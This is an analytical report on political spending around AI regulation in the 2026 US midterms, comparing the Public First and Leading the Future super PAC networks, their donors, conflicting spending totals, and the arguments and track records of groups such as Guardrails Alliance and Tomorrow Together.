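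Limits on direct contributions to campaigns are low, so employees who want to give more have to give to a super PAC. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, gave $7,000 to each of several campaigns and gave Dream NYC, the pro-Bores group, its first $50,000. Transformer's tracker now lists $790,000 from Ziegler to Dream NYC and nothing to the group from other Anthropic employees.

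In April, Anthropic also set up a conventional corporate PAC, AnthroPAC, which may give directly to candidates. OpenAI has no equivalent. Employees fund AnthroPAC through voluntary contributions, capped at $5,000 per person per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). It has raised about $360,000.

### The industry's donors

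Four people gave $75 million of the $75.5 million in disclosed money that Leading the Future, the lead super PAC, had raised by the end of March. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026). Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big.

Greg Brockman's donations, like those of Anthropic's employees, raise the question of whether a personal gift should count as the company's. The Brockmans gave personally, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. Transformer noted that this puts some distance between OpenAI and one of the largest donors to the pro-industry campaign. If Amodei's $1 million doesn't count as Anthropic's money, then Brockman's $12.5 million doesn't count as OpenAI's, even though each runs a company with a great deal at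 stake in AI policy. The contractor ban also affects both sides. Perplexity is a government contractor, and its $100,000 for Leading the Future came from a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

Leading the Future's announced totals, like Public First's, are much larger than the amounts in its filings. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its super PACs had disclosed only about $50 million by then. By April 2026 it had told Axios the total was more than $140 million. Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) for January through March shows another $25.2 million raised and $51.1 million in the bank. The rest may be pledges or money given to Build American AI, its nonprofit arm, which doesn't disclose its donors either. Neither network's announced total is therefore a reliable measure of the money available for candidates.

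### Comparing the two networks

The most useful comparison separates what each network says it raised from what its super PACs reported.

| | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by its own account | More than $80 million by June 30, before Anthropic's second $20 million | More than $140 million by April |
| Raised by its super PACs, from FEC filings | About $29.7 million by September 30 | About $76 million by November |
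| Spent for or against federal candidates | $26.4 million by December 1 | $37.3 million by November |
| Left unspent by its super PACs | $1.8 million on September 30 | Just over $20 million after the election |
| Held by its nonprofit | Not public | Not public |

Some of these figures will change. The super PACs' reports on the final weeks of the campaign were due on December 3. The Public First side's totals for money raised and money unspent run only through September 30, and a late transfer from the nonprofit would raise them.

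The $76 million figure for the industry network is lower than the $80.8 million in Citation Needed's profile *Leading the Future*, which appears to count one transfer twice. The profile says Think Big raised $5.5 million of its own. Transformer's list of Think Big's donors contains only $500,000 from Conway and $24.5 million from the Leading the Future committee, so the other $5 million almost certainly came from that committee, whose receipts the profile already includes.

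At the end of June, Leading the Future had $31.5 million in the bank, while the three Public First super PACs had about $2.1 million between them, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The gap in unspent money is smaller than it looks from those balances, because Public First keeps its reserves in its nonprofit and transfers money to the super PACs as races come up. Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit in the three months that included the New York primary. However, part of the nonprofit's reserve was Anthropic's money and off limits.

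About $18 million of the industry side's money is in neither the candidate spending nor the money left over. Some of it paid for operations, and some may have gone to state races or to Build American AI, which the network helps fund. It is also hard to tell who ultimately received the money that Leading the Future spent. The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to the Intercept's request for comment.

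### Why the published totals disagree

Public First says it spent over $63 million, more than twice the $26.4 million that its super PACs reported spending on candidates. The difference must be money that doesn't appear as independent expenditures. The most likely part is the nonprofit's issue ads, including the $15 million project for Republicans announced in July. State races, staff and lobbying would account for more. The $63 million total is a fair measure of the operation's size, but it shouldn't be compared with another group's spending on candidates.

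Most trackers count only independent expenditures in federal races, because the FEC publishes those quickly. All of the data in Transformer's tracker come from the FEC, according to *About This Tracker*, so it misses whatever the two networks spent around state races, such as Marsha Blackburn's and Byron Donalds's campaigns for governor. It lists transfers between committees separately, which avoids double-counting money that moves from Leading the Future to Think Big and then into an ad.

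Totals also depend on the date and on which groups a tracker includes. CNBC counted at least $44 million from the two networks by the end of June. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* gave a total of $47.1 million a week earlier, partly because it included $1.9 million from Meta. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending across all the primaries at $50.7 million, including $21.3 million spent supporting or opposing Bores.

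Even the figures for a single race can differ. Transformer's December count puts the Public First network's spending at $15 million on Bores and $26.4 million overall, compared with $13.2 million and $23.3 million in Citation Needed's October count. Spending on other candidates in the last weeks of the campaign accounts for part of the difference in the totals, but not for the difference on Bores, because the New York primary was long over by October. The Bores figures may differ because committees report the same ad twice, first in a rapid notice and again in their regular reports, and trackers have to work out which entries are duplicates.

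Estimates differ most on which side spent more. Gage, using Transformer's data as of November 6, reports that safety-side groups spent $44.4 million and the industry side spent $27.9 million. By those figures, the safety side spent about 59% more.

The industry figure is almost certainly too low. By December 1, Transformer's own tracker listed $18.8 million for Think Big and $2.5 million for Building the Future, a committee the network created late in the campaign to support pro-data center candidates, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026). Citation Needed puts American Mission, the Republican arm, at $16.3 million. Together these come to about $37.6 million, close to Citation Needed's own total of $37.3 million for the network. The November 6 data were incomplete for at least one race. They listed $3.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in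 South Carolina, when press reports had already put the amount at $4.8 million. Citation Needed puts it at $5.2 million.

Molly White's overall total also suggests that White's and Transformer's trackers disagree mainly about the industry's spending, though they may not cover exactly the same committees. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that White counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Subtracting $37.3 million for Leading the Future leaves about $42 million for the other AI super PACs, close to Transformer's $44.4 million for the safety side.

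The $44.4 million also covers a broader set of groups than the label "safety-side" implies, including You Can Push Back, Dream NYC, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. Gage classifies the last two as AI populists because their main concern is who controls AI. Industry-friendly groups outside Leading the Future also spent money, including about $2 million by Alliance for a Better Future on three Senate races.

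With the corrected figure, the groups opposing the industry's political money spent somewhat more on federal candidates than Leading the Future did, perhaps $44 million compared with $37 million. The Public First network alone spent $26.4 million, while Leading the Future, its main rival, spent $37.3 million. Leading the Future also finished with more than $20 million unspent, about three-quarters of what Public First's super PACs spent on candidates in the whole campaign.

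## The case for matching the industry's money

Supporters of a large safety fund and the founders of Leading the Future both concluded from the 2024 elections that Fairshake's money had worked. In the fall of 2025, Daniel Eth, who writes as danieleth, predicted that unless something changed, the AI industry would become about as dominant in politics as crypto had. After Carson and Stewart's plans for Public First became public, Eth now thought, for six reasons, that a fund with perhaps half of the industry's money could hold the industry off, and that the fight might even leave supporters of regulation stronger than before.

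### Eth's six reasons

Campaign money has diminishing returns, both within a primary and across races, since a group spends first where it cares most.

In this invented example, a group's first $1 million of ads in a House primary gains its candidate 4,000 votes, the second million gains 2,000, the third 1,000 and the fourth 500. The industry side spends $4 million and gains 7,500 votes. The safety side spends $2 million and gains 6,000, offsetting 80% of the industry's gain with half the money.

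The same arithmetic weakens Eth's closing suggestion that Public First's donors should perhaps match the industry dollar for dollar. Another $2 million in this primary would gain the safety side only 1,500 votes, and would probably do more in a race where nobody had advertised yet. Eth argued that early investors in companies like Anthropic could afford to match the industry, and that Public First would have a "social mandate" to do so because Leading the Future had started the fight. Both points may be true, but they don't show that matching is the best use of the money.

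Eth's second reason is public opinion. Eth wrote that in nearly every poll, voters of both parties distrust AI and want more regulation of it. Public opinion alone doesn't protect a legislator from millions of dollars in attack ads. But when large donors spend on both sides, their money partly cancels out, and politicians have more reason to follow the voters. Industry support could also become an embarrassment.

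Eth also thought most politicians already lean toward regulation. Their instincts on a new subject probably resemble the public's, and many are tired of technology companies that oppose almost any rule. Public First gave them a large donor to side with.

The fourth reason is salience, the weight an issue carries in people's decisions. Spending by either network draws attention to AI, and two rival super PACs make a good news story. As more people base their votes on AI, politicians have to pay more attention to what voters want from it. However, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* reports that most of the ads dealt with healthcare, the cost of living and corruption, so public attention to AI has to come mostly from news coverage.

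Eth's fifth reason was that Public First would have fewer aims. Eth thought Leading the Future would probably also fight local opponents of data centers and lobby for more energy production, while Public First could stay out of those disputes. This prediction held up fairly well, since the industry network created a committee for pro-data center candidates late in the campaign.

Finally, politicians had always known that AI companies could spend heavily on elections, and had presumably allowed for it, but they had not expected a serious opponent. Eth thought that if Public First spent $50 million against the industry's $100 million, politicians would mostly notice how much the smaller side had managed to raise.

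The arguments from public opinion, politicians' instincts and salience all weaken if the polls are misleading, because more attention to AI helps the safety side only if voters favor regulation, and Eth inferred politicians' instincts partly from the public's. The arguments from diminishing returns, narrower aims and surprise don't depend on the polls. They would justify having a counterweight even if the public were evenly split, but they wouldn't give much reason to expect the smaller side to win.

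### Why no official should stand alone

Carson and Stewart give a simpler reason. Their launch statement, quoted in Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, promised to support candidates who would defend the public against "those who aim to buy their way out of sensible AI regulation". Carson later promised that no official who backs safeguards would stand alone, which matters to a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a safety bill. Most voters will never hear of the bill, and the sponsor's own campaign would struggle to answer an industry super PAC in time. A fund that already exists changes what the legislator expects, even before anyone has bought an ad.

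There is some evidence that the fear was real. Eric Neyman, who organized a group to rank political donations by their effect on the long-term future, wrote in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) that he had heard from friends working on AI policy in Washington that members of Congress were being told to avoid pro-safety positions in case Leading the Future attacked them. This account is secondhand and comes from a supporter of Bores, but it describes the reaction that the Fairshake method is designed to produce.

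By June 2026 Carson was going further, saying in the statement Axios reported that the political risk was now in "ignoring the public demand for safeguards". Stewart added that protecting children and workers and keeping advanced technology from China were not partisan issues. Carson had told Roll Call for *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026) that voters' worries, especially about jobs and children's safety, would eventually push Congress to regulate. If that's right, the fund's main job is to keep sympathetic legislators in office and willing to speak up until Congress acts.

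### The appeals for Bores

Bores was the obvious test of this promise. Supporters began asking for direct donations on October 20, 2025, the day he entered the race. Many of them asked on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, discussion sites where people worried about AI risk often post.

In his appeal, *Tech PACs are closing in on the almonds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander noted that Americans spent about $5 billion on the 2018 elections and $12 billion on almonds. He argued that politics is so cheap that one or two billionaires can distort it, but a committed group of ordinary well-off people can also push back. A thousand effective altruists giving the $7,000 maximum would supply $7 million of hard money.

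In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), Neyman estimated that $85,000 given on the first day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point, from about 20%. The reasoning was roughly that one more vote costs about $300 in advertising, so $300,000 gains 1,000 votes. Neyman put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%, which works out to about $190,000 per percentage point. Neyman valued first-day money at 2.5 times as much, because an impressive opening total attracts endorsements, then cut the estimated benefit by 10% because the industry might respond by spending more.

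Neyman then estimated how much electing Bores would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government might lower that risk by 5 percentage points. Congress might account for a tenth of that effect, and having Bores as a member might make Congress 2% better on AI. Neyman multiplied these guesses and doubled the result to allow for other influence, such as a later cabinet post, which gave a reduction in risk of about 1 in 5,000. In December, Neyman rated donations to Bores as about 25 times as valuable as donations to standard AI safety charities, or about 10 times for a donor who cared only about preventing an AI takeover.

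Neyman deserves credit for showing the steps, and Michael Dickens checked some of them in *Epistemic spot check* (2025). Dickens found the structure reasonable but the uncertainty larger. Neyman's middle range for the cost of one percentage point was $40,000 to $170,000, while Dickens's was $36,000 to $380,000. The cost of a vote was by far the most important input, and Dickens's middle range for it spanned a factor of ten. Dickens also called two other inputs, the early-money bonus and the discount for industry retaliation, "completely made up". Dickens did not check the value of the seat, which is the shakier half of the argument because nobody has a good way to measure whether one member makes Congress 2% better on AI or 0.2%.

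By April 2026, Neyman now gave Bores a 30% chance of winning and thought the industry's attacks had helped by bringing favorable press coverage. Neyman also thought a win would be more valuable than before, because it would make Leading the Future seem less frightening to other legislators. But a $3,500 donation would now gain about five votes instead of twelve, raising the cost per vote from about $290 to $700. Each extra dollar gained fewer votes because Bores had raised more than Neyman expected and outside groups were spending more too. Neyman still considered the campaign the best donation available for making AI go well. Bores lost the primary in June.

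Some readers doubted the whole approach. In 2022 effective altruists had helped make Carrick Flynn's House campaign in Oregon one of the best-funded primary campaigns ever, but Flynn got about half as many votes as the winner. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, written after that defeat, argued that the movement would do better to influence existing officials than to elect its own. Jeff Kaufman, who had donated to Flynn, drew the narrower lesson in *Coming around to political donations* (2026) that it was important to check early whether voters like the candidate. Bores had already won a seat in New York's state legislature. Kaufman decided to make political donations his main form of giving, because most charitable money can't legally go to candidates and billionaires face the same limit on donations to candidates as anyone else. A LessWrong commenter worried that a candidate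 who described AI safety as good for innovation might oppose a ban on frontier development if one ever became possible.

The most debated drawback of donating was that donations are public, so giving to a Democrat could count against someone who later applied for a job in a Republican administration. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* included a scored questionnaire for deciding who should refrain from donating. It advised people seriously considering policy careers not to donate in most cases, and told everyone else that donations under $500 weren't worth the trouble. It also warned that if everyone who understood AI safety stayed neutral, the politicians championing it would be "left high and dry".

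One commenter on Neyman's post replied that nobody looks up donations. Another, who had looked them up out of interest, called this irresponsible advice and said people in government had confirmed that the Trump administration was illegally checking applicants' support for Democrats. The first commenter partly conceded but still thought that most donors overestimate their chances of ever working in government. Both could be right, since the risk is serious for the few people with a realistic route into a federal job but small for the engineers who make up much of the forum's audience.

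### What pollsters asked

Support for AI regulation is broad, even when some survey questions include a tradeoff. Gallup's 2025 survey, the source of the 80% figure that NOTUS cited, asked respondents to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Only 9% chose speed, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents.

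Specific measures also poll well. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults in which 89% supported making companies disclose safety test results for their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent reviews before those systems were deployed, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. Respondents were also suspicious of rules drafted by the industry, which 43% thought mainly benefit the companies and 9% thought mainly protect the public.

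Public support for regulating AI appears to have grown. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, which favors regulation, cites a September 2024 YouGov poll in which 72% of respondents, including 66% of Trump's supporters, wanted more regulation of the AI industry. The overall figure was up 15 points in a year. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

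Poll results still depend on how questions are worded. *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), a survey by the free-speech group FIRE, found that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and that the same share were concerned about the government regulating it. Voters also split by party when asked about more than general safeguards. A survey of 1,002 registered voters reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

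Eth accused the tech industry of using "bonkers" methods to get more favorable poll results, but some pollsters also favor the safety side. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* gave 1,007 likely voters forced choices. They preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Forced choices don't reflect that many people have barely thought about the subject, but the margins are so wide that better wording probably wouldn't reverse the result.

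More importantly, these answers don't show which of the two networks voters agree with on preemption. A voter who wants AI companies to test their models might accept or reject a federal law that overrides New York's law.

### Whether voters act on it

Support in polls may not change how people vote. Axios observed in July 2026 that, after tens of millions of dollars in spending, candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

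In NBC's exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, as Gage notes. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that such polls, along with local votes against data centers, made it obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI had won. But she concludes too much from this evidence. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that more voters named corruption, the cost of living or the Iran war. It calls AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, even though the center would have every reason to claim a victory. The poll question also combined AI with data centers, so it would count someone angry about an electricity bill. And in the AP-NORC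 poll, few people thought either party was better on AI, which makes it hard for voters to express a view on AI by choosing a party.

Eth's argument can still hold despite all of this, because it doesn't need most voters to care about AI. In the invented primary, the industry's $4 million was worth 7,500 votes. If turnout was 90,000 and nobody ran ads in response, more than 8% of voters would have to choose the safety candidate because of AI to make up the difference. If the safety side spends its $2 million, the gap shrinks to 1,500 votes, and fewer than 2% would be enough. Safety spending makes it possible for a small number of issue voters to change the result, which seems to be the best reason for having a counterweight.

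### What the view predicts

If the view is right, heavy spending by both networks in the same race should mostly have cancelled out, and the result should have depended on endorsements and the candidates themselves. One or two losses by safety-backed candidates in such races wouldn't refute the view, but a run of them with no other obvious cause would be much harder to explain.

Industry attacks should also have brought their targets publicity and money. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026), published the day before Bores lost, Kelsey Piper argued that they had, noting that he gained support after being attacked.

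If the protection argument is right, legislators in both parties who had kept quiet about AI and never received any money should have become more willing to sponsor safeguards, and their advisers should have stopped discouraging them. If they instead took Bores's defeat as a warning, the promise of protection failed in the most important case.

Any influence a safety fund gained by surprising politicians should fade by 2028, because it can surprise them only once. If the safety side's advantage comes mostly from public opinion, that advantage should grow as more people vote based on AI.

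## The case for making AI industry money a liability

Public First tries to protect candidates from the industry's money. In 2026 two smaller super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to turn voters against candidates the industry supports. If that works, safety advocates don't have to match Leading the Future's budget, because more industry spending on a candidate gives them more material for ads against that candidate.

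### Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together

Guardrails Alliance launched on June 18, 2026. Democratic organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix founded it with money from tech employees, labor unions and parents, according to The Next Web (2026). Gage lists AI industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors among the donors. Blavity reported that the group had raised about $5 million and wanted at least $15 million more. Its filing for the end of June showed nearly $400,000 in cash, according to Axios, and its only ads by then had cost $250,000, so some of the $5 million may have been pledges.

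In October the group spent $1.2 million on streaming TV and online ads against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had backed. They were Republicans Aaron Flint of Montana and Jay Feely of Arizona, and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Guardrails later added two more Republicans to its targets, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and Laurie Buckhout, a House candidate in North Carolina.

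Tomorrow Together started in September. Its two founders are Rob Flaherty, who ran digital strategy for President Biden, and Karthik Ganapathy, who was a communications director for Senator Bernie Sanders. The group spent $4 million on ads against four House Republicans in close races: Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett of Michigan. It then bought $2.5 million in ads against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026).

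Both groups worry mainly about who controls AI. Thomas told the New York Times that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector." Public First's platform, by contrast, addresses dangers that would exist no matter who owned the AI companies, such as a model that can help design a biological weapon.

The two approaches can lead to opposite treatment of the same politician. In April, 14 advocacy groups asked several House Democrats, including Gomez and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, to reject Leading the Future's endorsement, according to Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026). Public First Action ran its ad praising Gottheimer. A group that cares mainly about a politician's position on AI can praise someone the industry also likes, which is harder for a group that wants to make the industry's support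 embarrassing.

### How an endorsement becomes an attack

Guardrails says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic." When Leading the Future endorses a candidate or buys ads, its FEC filings soon make this public. Guardrails then tells voters who is paying and suggests what the funders want in return.

Its first ads used a version of this approach to support Alex Bores, whom the industry was attacking. The American Prospect describes two videos about how badly AI billionaires wanted to stop him, with a message that began "AI oligarchs and one of Trump's biggest donors are spending millions." Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) reports that by the fall, an ad in North Carolina's 1st district was attacking Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support.

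The candidate has few good answers to such an ad. A super PAC doesn't give its money to the campaign, so the campaign can't return it. The candidate can disavow the help, which annoys a rich ally, or stay quiet and appear to have been bought. Common Dreams quotes one critic, McGlynn, saying that candidates who take money from opponents of all regulation have "lost credibility," even if they say they favor some rules.

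Industry money is a liability only if it loses a candidate more votes than it gains. In the invented primary from the previous section, the first $1 million of ads gained 4,000 votes and 90,000 people voted. If the attack over industry money loses the candidate 1,000 votes, the industry's help still brings a net gain of 3,000, and most candidates will welcome it. To make the money a liability, the attack has to change the minds of more than 4,000 people, or about 4.4% of voters, which would be hard for a small ad campaign. A smaller effect would still be useful because each industry dollar would gain fewer votes.

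The method also works better against the industry's rewards than against its threats. Making the industry's endorsement embarrassing does little to help a candidate who fears $5 million in attack ads. In mid-September, three months after Guardrails launched, strategists in three top House races were still telling Democrats to avoid talking about AI regulation in case tech groups spent against them (Goddard 2026, *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate*, citing Politico). Ganapathy answered that there is "zero risk to being anti-Big Tech CEO at this moment."

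Donors may be easier to embarrass than candidates. By early October, OpenAI president Greg Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers, whom Guardrails had helped rally, according to Curi.

### The ads against Derrick Van Orden

Tomorrow Together's ads were less about money than Guardrails' strategy would suggest. In Wisconsin, the case against Van Orden rested on his vote for a budget bill that the House passed in May 2025, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The other three House members on the group's list also voted for the bill. Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, describes this vote as the basis of the whole $4 million campaign.

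Some of the ads warned that AI chatbots could leave children "groomed" and "manipulated," and blamed the Republicans for blocking state safety laws. Others linked the vote to data centers, lost jobs and "the end of the world." They closed with "Lining their pockets, emptying yours," according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026).

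This is effective advertising, but it stretches the record. Van Orden voted for the moratorium on state laws as one provision of President Trump's main tax bill, which nearly every House Republican supported for other reasons. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 that July, so it never took effect.

The closing line accuses the four of making the industry richer at voters' expense. That accusation would work even if none of them had received industry support, so their defeats are weak evidence about whether such support loses candidates votes. The ads are a better test of whether voting for preemption loses them votes.

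### Did all 11 targets lose?

Gage credits the two groups with a record of "11 for 11," counting six targets for Tomorrow Together and five for Guardrails. All the targets lost, but there were only ten of them, because Husted was on both lists. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that swing.

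It is possible to get a rough idea of how impressive nine Republican losses are. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at the 12 competitive races called by the next morning in which crypto or AI super PACs had spent, and found that their side had lost nine. Suppose each of the nine Republicans therefore had a 75% chance of losing without any AI ads. If the races were independent, all nine would lose about 8% of the time. With a 90% chance each, they would all lose about 39% of the time. The real figure should be higher in both cases, because a national swing moves close races in the same direction. (The 75% is only a rough baseline, since some of the races White counted are also on the groups' lists.)

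The groups also chose their targets late, when polls and race ratings already showed which candidates were in trouble. That can inflate their record as much as Fairshake's habit of backing likely winners inflates its own. According to White, Fairshake's candidates in 2026 won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Late targeting is a weaker explanation for Marshall's loss, because Kansas reliably elects Republican senators, but the national swing could account for his loss too.

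In Ohio, the AI ads were a small part of a very expensive race. The crypto industry spent $64 million against Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, and Senate Majority PAC, which supports Democrats, announced an additional $24 million in television ads about tariffs, the Iran war and Husted's vote to cut Medicaid. Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million for Ohio and Kansas combined was about a tenth of that ad purchase alone. Brown's win shows that heavy industry spending can fail, but it would be a stretch to credit the AI groups for that failure.

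Leading the Future is known to have backed only four of the ten: Flint, Feely, Buckhout and Gomez. Their races are the closest thing to a test of the theory. Few other races could have tested it, because AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, as Sledge found in late October.

Flaherty called the House campaign "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy." It had no control group, but researchers could still compare the ten candidates with similar candidates whom neither group attacked, to see whether the ten did worse than expected given their districts and the year. That would be much more informative than counting losses.

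### Jimmy Gomez's loss

Gomez is the only target whose defeat the Democratic wave can't explain. California sends the top two primary finishers to the general election regardless of party, and in the 34th district both were Democrats. With 73% of ballots counted, the challenger, Angela Gonzales-Torres, led Gomez 58.7% to 41.3%, according to the New York Post's *Democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres unseats Jimmy Gomez in LA House race*.

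Voters had a more obvious reason to reject Gomez. CNN reported in June that the House Ethics Committee was investigating him over possible sexual misconduct, and the committee confirmed the investigation in August. Gomez admitted to "personal mistakes" but denied breaking House rules. He was also a close ally of Eric Swalwell, a disgraced former congressman (Rynning, 2026, *Newcomer Gonzales-Torres defeats incumbent in California's 34th Congressional District race*).

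The timing also counts against the AI explanation. Leading the Future's endorsement was public by mid-April, when the 14 groups asked Gomez to reject it, yet he still finished first in the June primary, with about 46% to Gonzales-Torres's 30.7%. *Establishment Dems Stave Off the Left in Key California Congressional Primaries* (Valdez, 2026) reports that his opponents had attacked him over Israel. *California Dem faces election turbulence* (Wu, 2026) reports that a poll showed the two in a statistical tie by early September, after the investigation became public. Gomez had already lost most of his lead when Guardrails announced its ads on October 7.

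The ads can't account for much of the final margin, though they may have helped turn a tie into a defeat. If the $1.2 million was split evenly three ways, $400,000 went into this race. At Eric Neyman's estimate of $290 to $700 per vote for advertising in the Bores primary, that would gain about 600 to 1,400 votes. Even with a turnout of only 100,000, Gonzales-Torres's margin would be about 17,000 votes.

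Other factors also contributed to Gomez's loss. The Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) backed Gonzales-Torres and at least five other candidates who won seats in Congress that week, according to Walker (2026), in *AIPAC-Funded House Dem Loses to DSA-Backed Challenger in California*. Gonzales-Torres had also pledged to refuse corporate and super PAC money, so an attack on Gomez's backers fit the campaign well. The loss shows that Guardrails would oppose a Democrat and that Leading the Future's support couldn't save an incumbent in this much trouble, but it doesn't show that the support hurt him.

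### Is this just a Democratic campaign against Big Tech?

This strategy risks tying AI safety to one party. A Republican president can veto any AI bill until January 2029, so a law will probably need Republican support. Yet nine of the ten targets were Republicans, and Gage describes the groups as wanting Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. Husted and Marshall were targeted even though they were among the 99 senators who voted to strip the moratorium. Tomorrow Together may have had other complaints against them, but a Republican could reasonably conclude that voting for state AI laws won't prevent them from being targeted.

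Guardrails can point to the ads against Gomez, which lost it some goodwill among Democrats it might later need. Tomorrow Together has no equivalent answer and doesn't seem to want one. Ganapathy says Republicans are "on the wrong side of an 80-20 issue," which implies they could escape the attacks by changing sides. But Flaherty and Ganapathy have also said they want to prove to their own party, some of whose big donors fund pro-AI super PACs, that attacking the industry wins votes.

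Republicans also used similar messages, but much less often. Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, found ads on data centers, Big Tech or children's online safety from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones between July and October. It cites estimates of about $60 million in spending on such ads.

Those ads also illustrate a second worry, that the groups are drawing on general anger at technology firms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. A new member who won because voters were angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on how to test a dangerous model, and may lose interest in AI once the bills come down.

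Tomorrow Together responds with polls it commissioned in the four House districts, which found voters more concerned about efforts to block state AI rules than about data centers. That would mean voters' anger extends to the subject safety advocates care about, though polls commissioned by the group itself deserve some caution. David Shor, a Democratic analyst, also told Politico that fears of catastrophic harm from AI had spiked. The objection is weaker against Guardrails, because anger at the people who control AI is close to the point of its campaign.

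That anger can also turn on the safety side's own donors. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, blamed "two big AI companies" for the spending on both sides and told them in the victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," according to Fortune (2026).

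## The case for caution and for many separate funds

Some people who fear catastrophic risks from AI also fear that political campaigning will harm their cause. Two months before Carson and Stewart announced Public First, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI policy, published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, which urged donors to stay away from efforts to turn public concern about AI into a mass movement. He later accepted that AI safety donors would spend large sums on elections, and argued that the money should go through many separate funds.

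### The argument against a mass movement

In September 2025 the protest group PauseAI was growing, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book on the danger of advanced AI. Some advocates hoped to organize worried voters into a bloc that politicians would have to court. Leicht thought a movement would put at risk two advantages AI safety already had, credible experts and a sympathetic public.

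The experts would suffer because officials would judge the whole field by its most extreme members. Few people know the arguments for AI safety in any detail, and protests get more attention than research papers. Studies of other causes suggest that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as clearly separate. In AI safety, the two groups would probably share donors, which could make them harder to tell apart.

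Leicht illustrated the risk to public support with the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. Senators took the opposition of conservatives such as Steve Bannon as a sign of what ordinary voters thought. If safety donors had organized that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. A senator who hears from 5,000 callers cares mostly about the much larger number of voters they seem to speak for, and it is harder to believe they speak for those voters when someone has paid to organize the calls.

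Leicht also doubted that advocates could control what a movement asked for. Safety policy has to change with the technology to stay useful. A movement formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would soon have been asking for something unworkable, and members often see a change of demands as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can count deaths, but the risk of extinction has no comparable measure. Leicht expected such a movement to drift toward causes with clearer demands, such as jobs, the environment or anger at big companies. Those causes are mostly stronger on the left, so the movement would probably become partisan. Politicians could then satisfy it with laws that did little about catastrophic risk.

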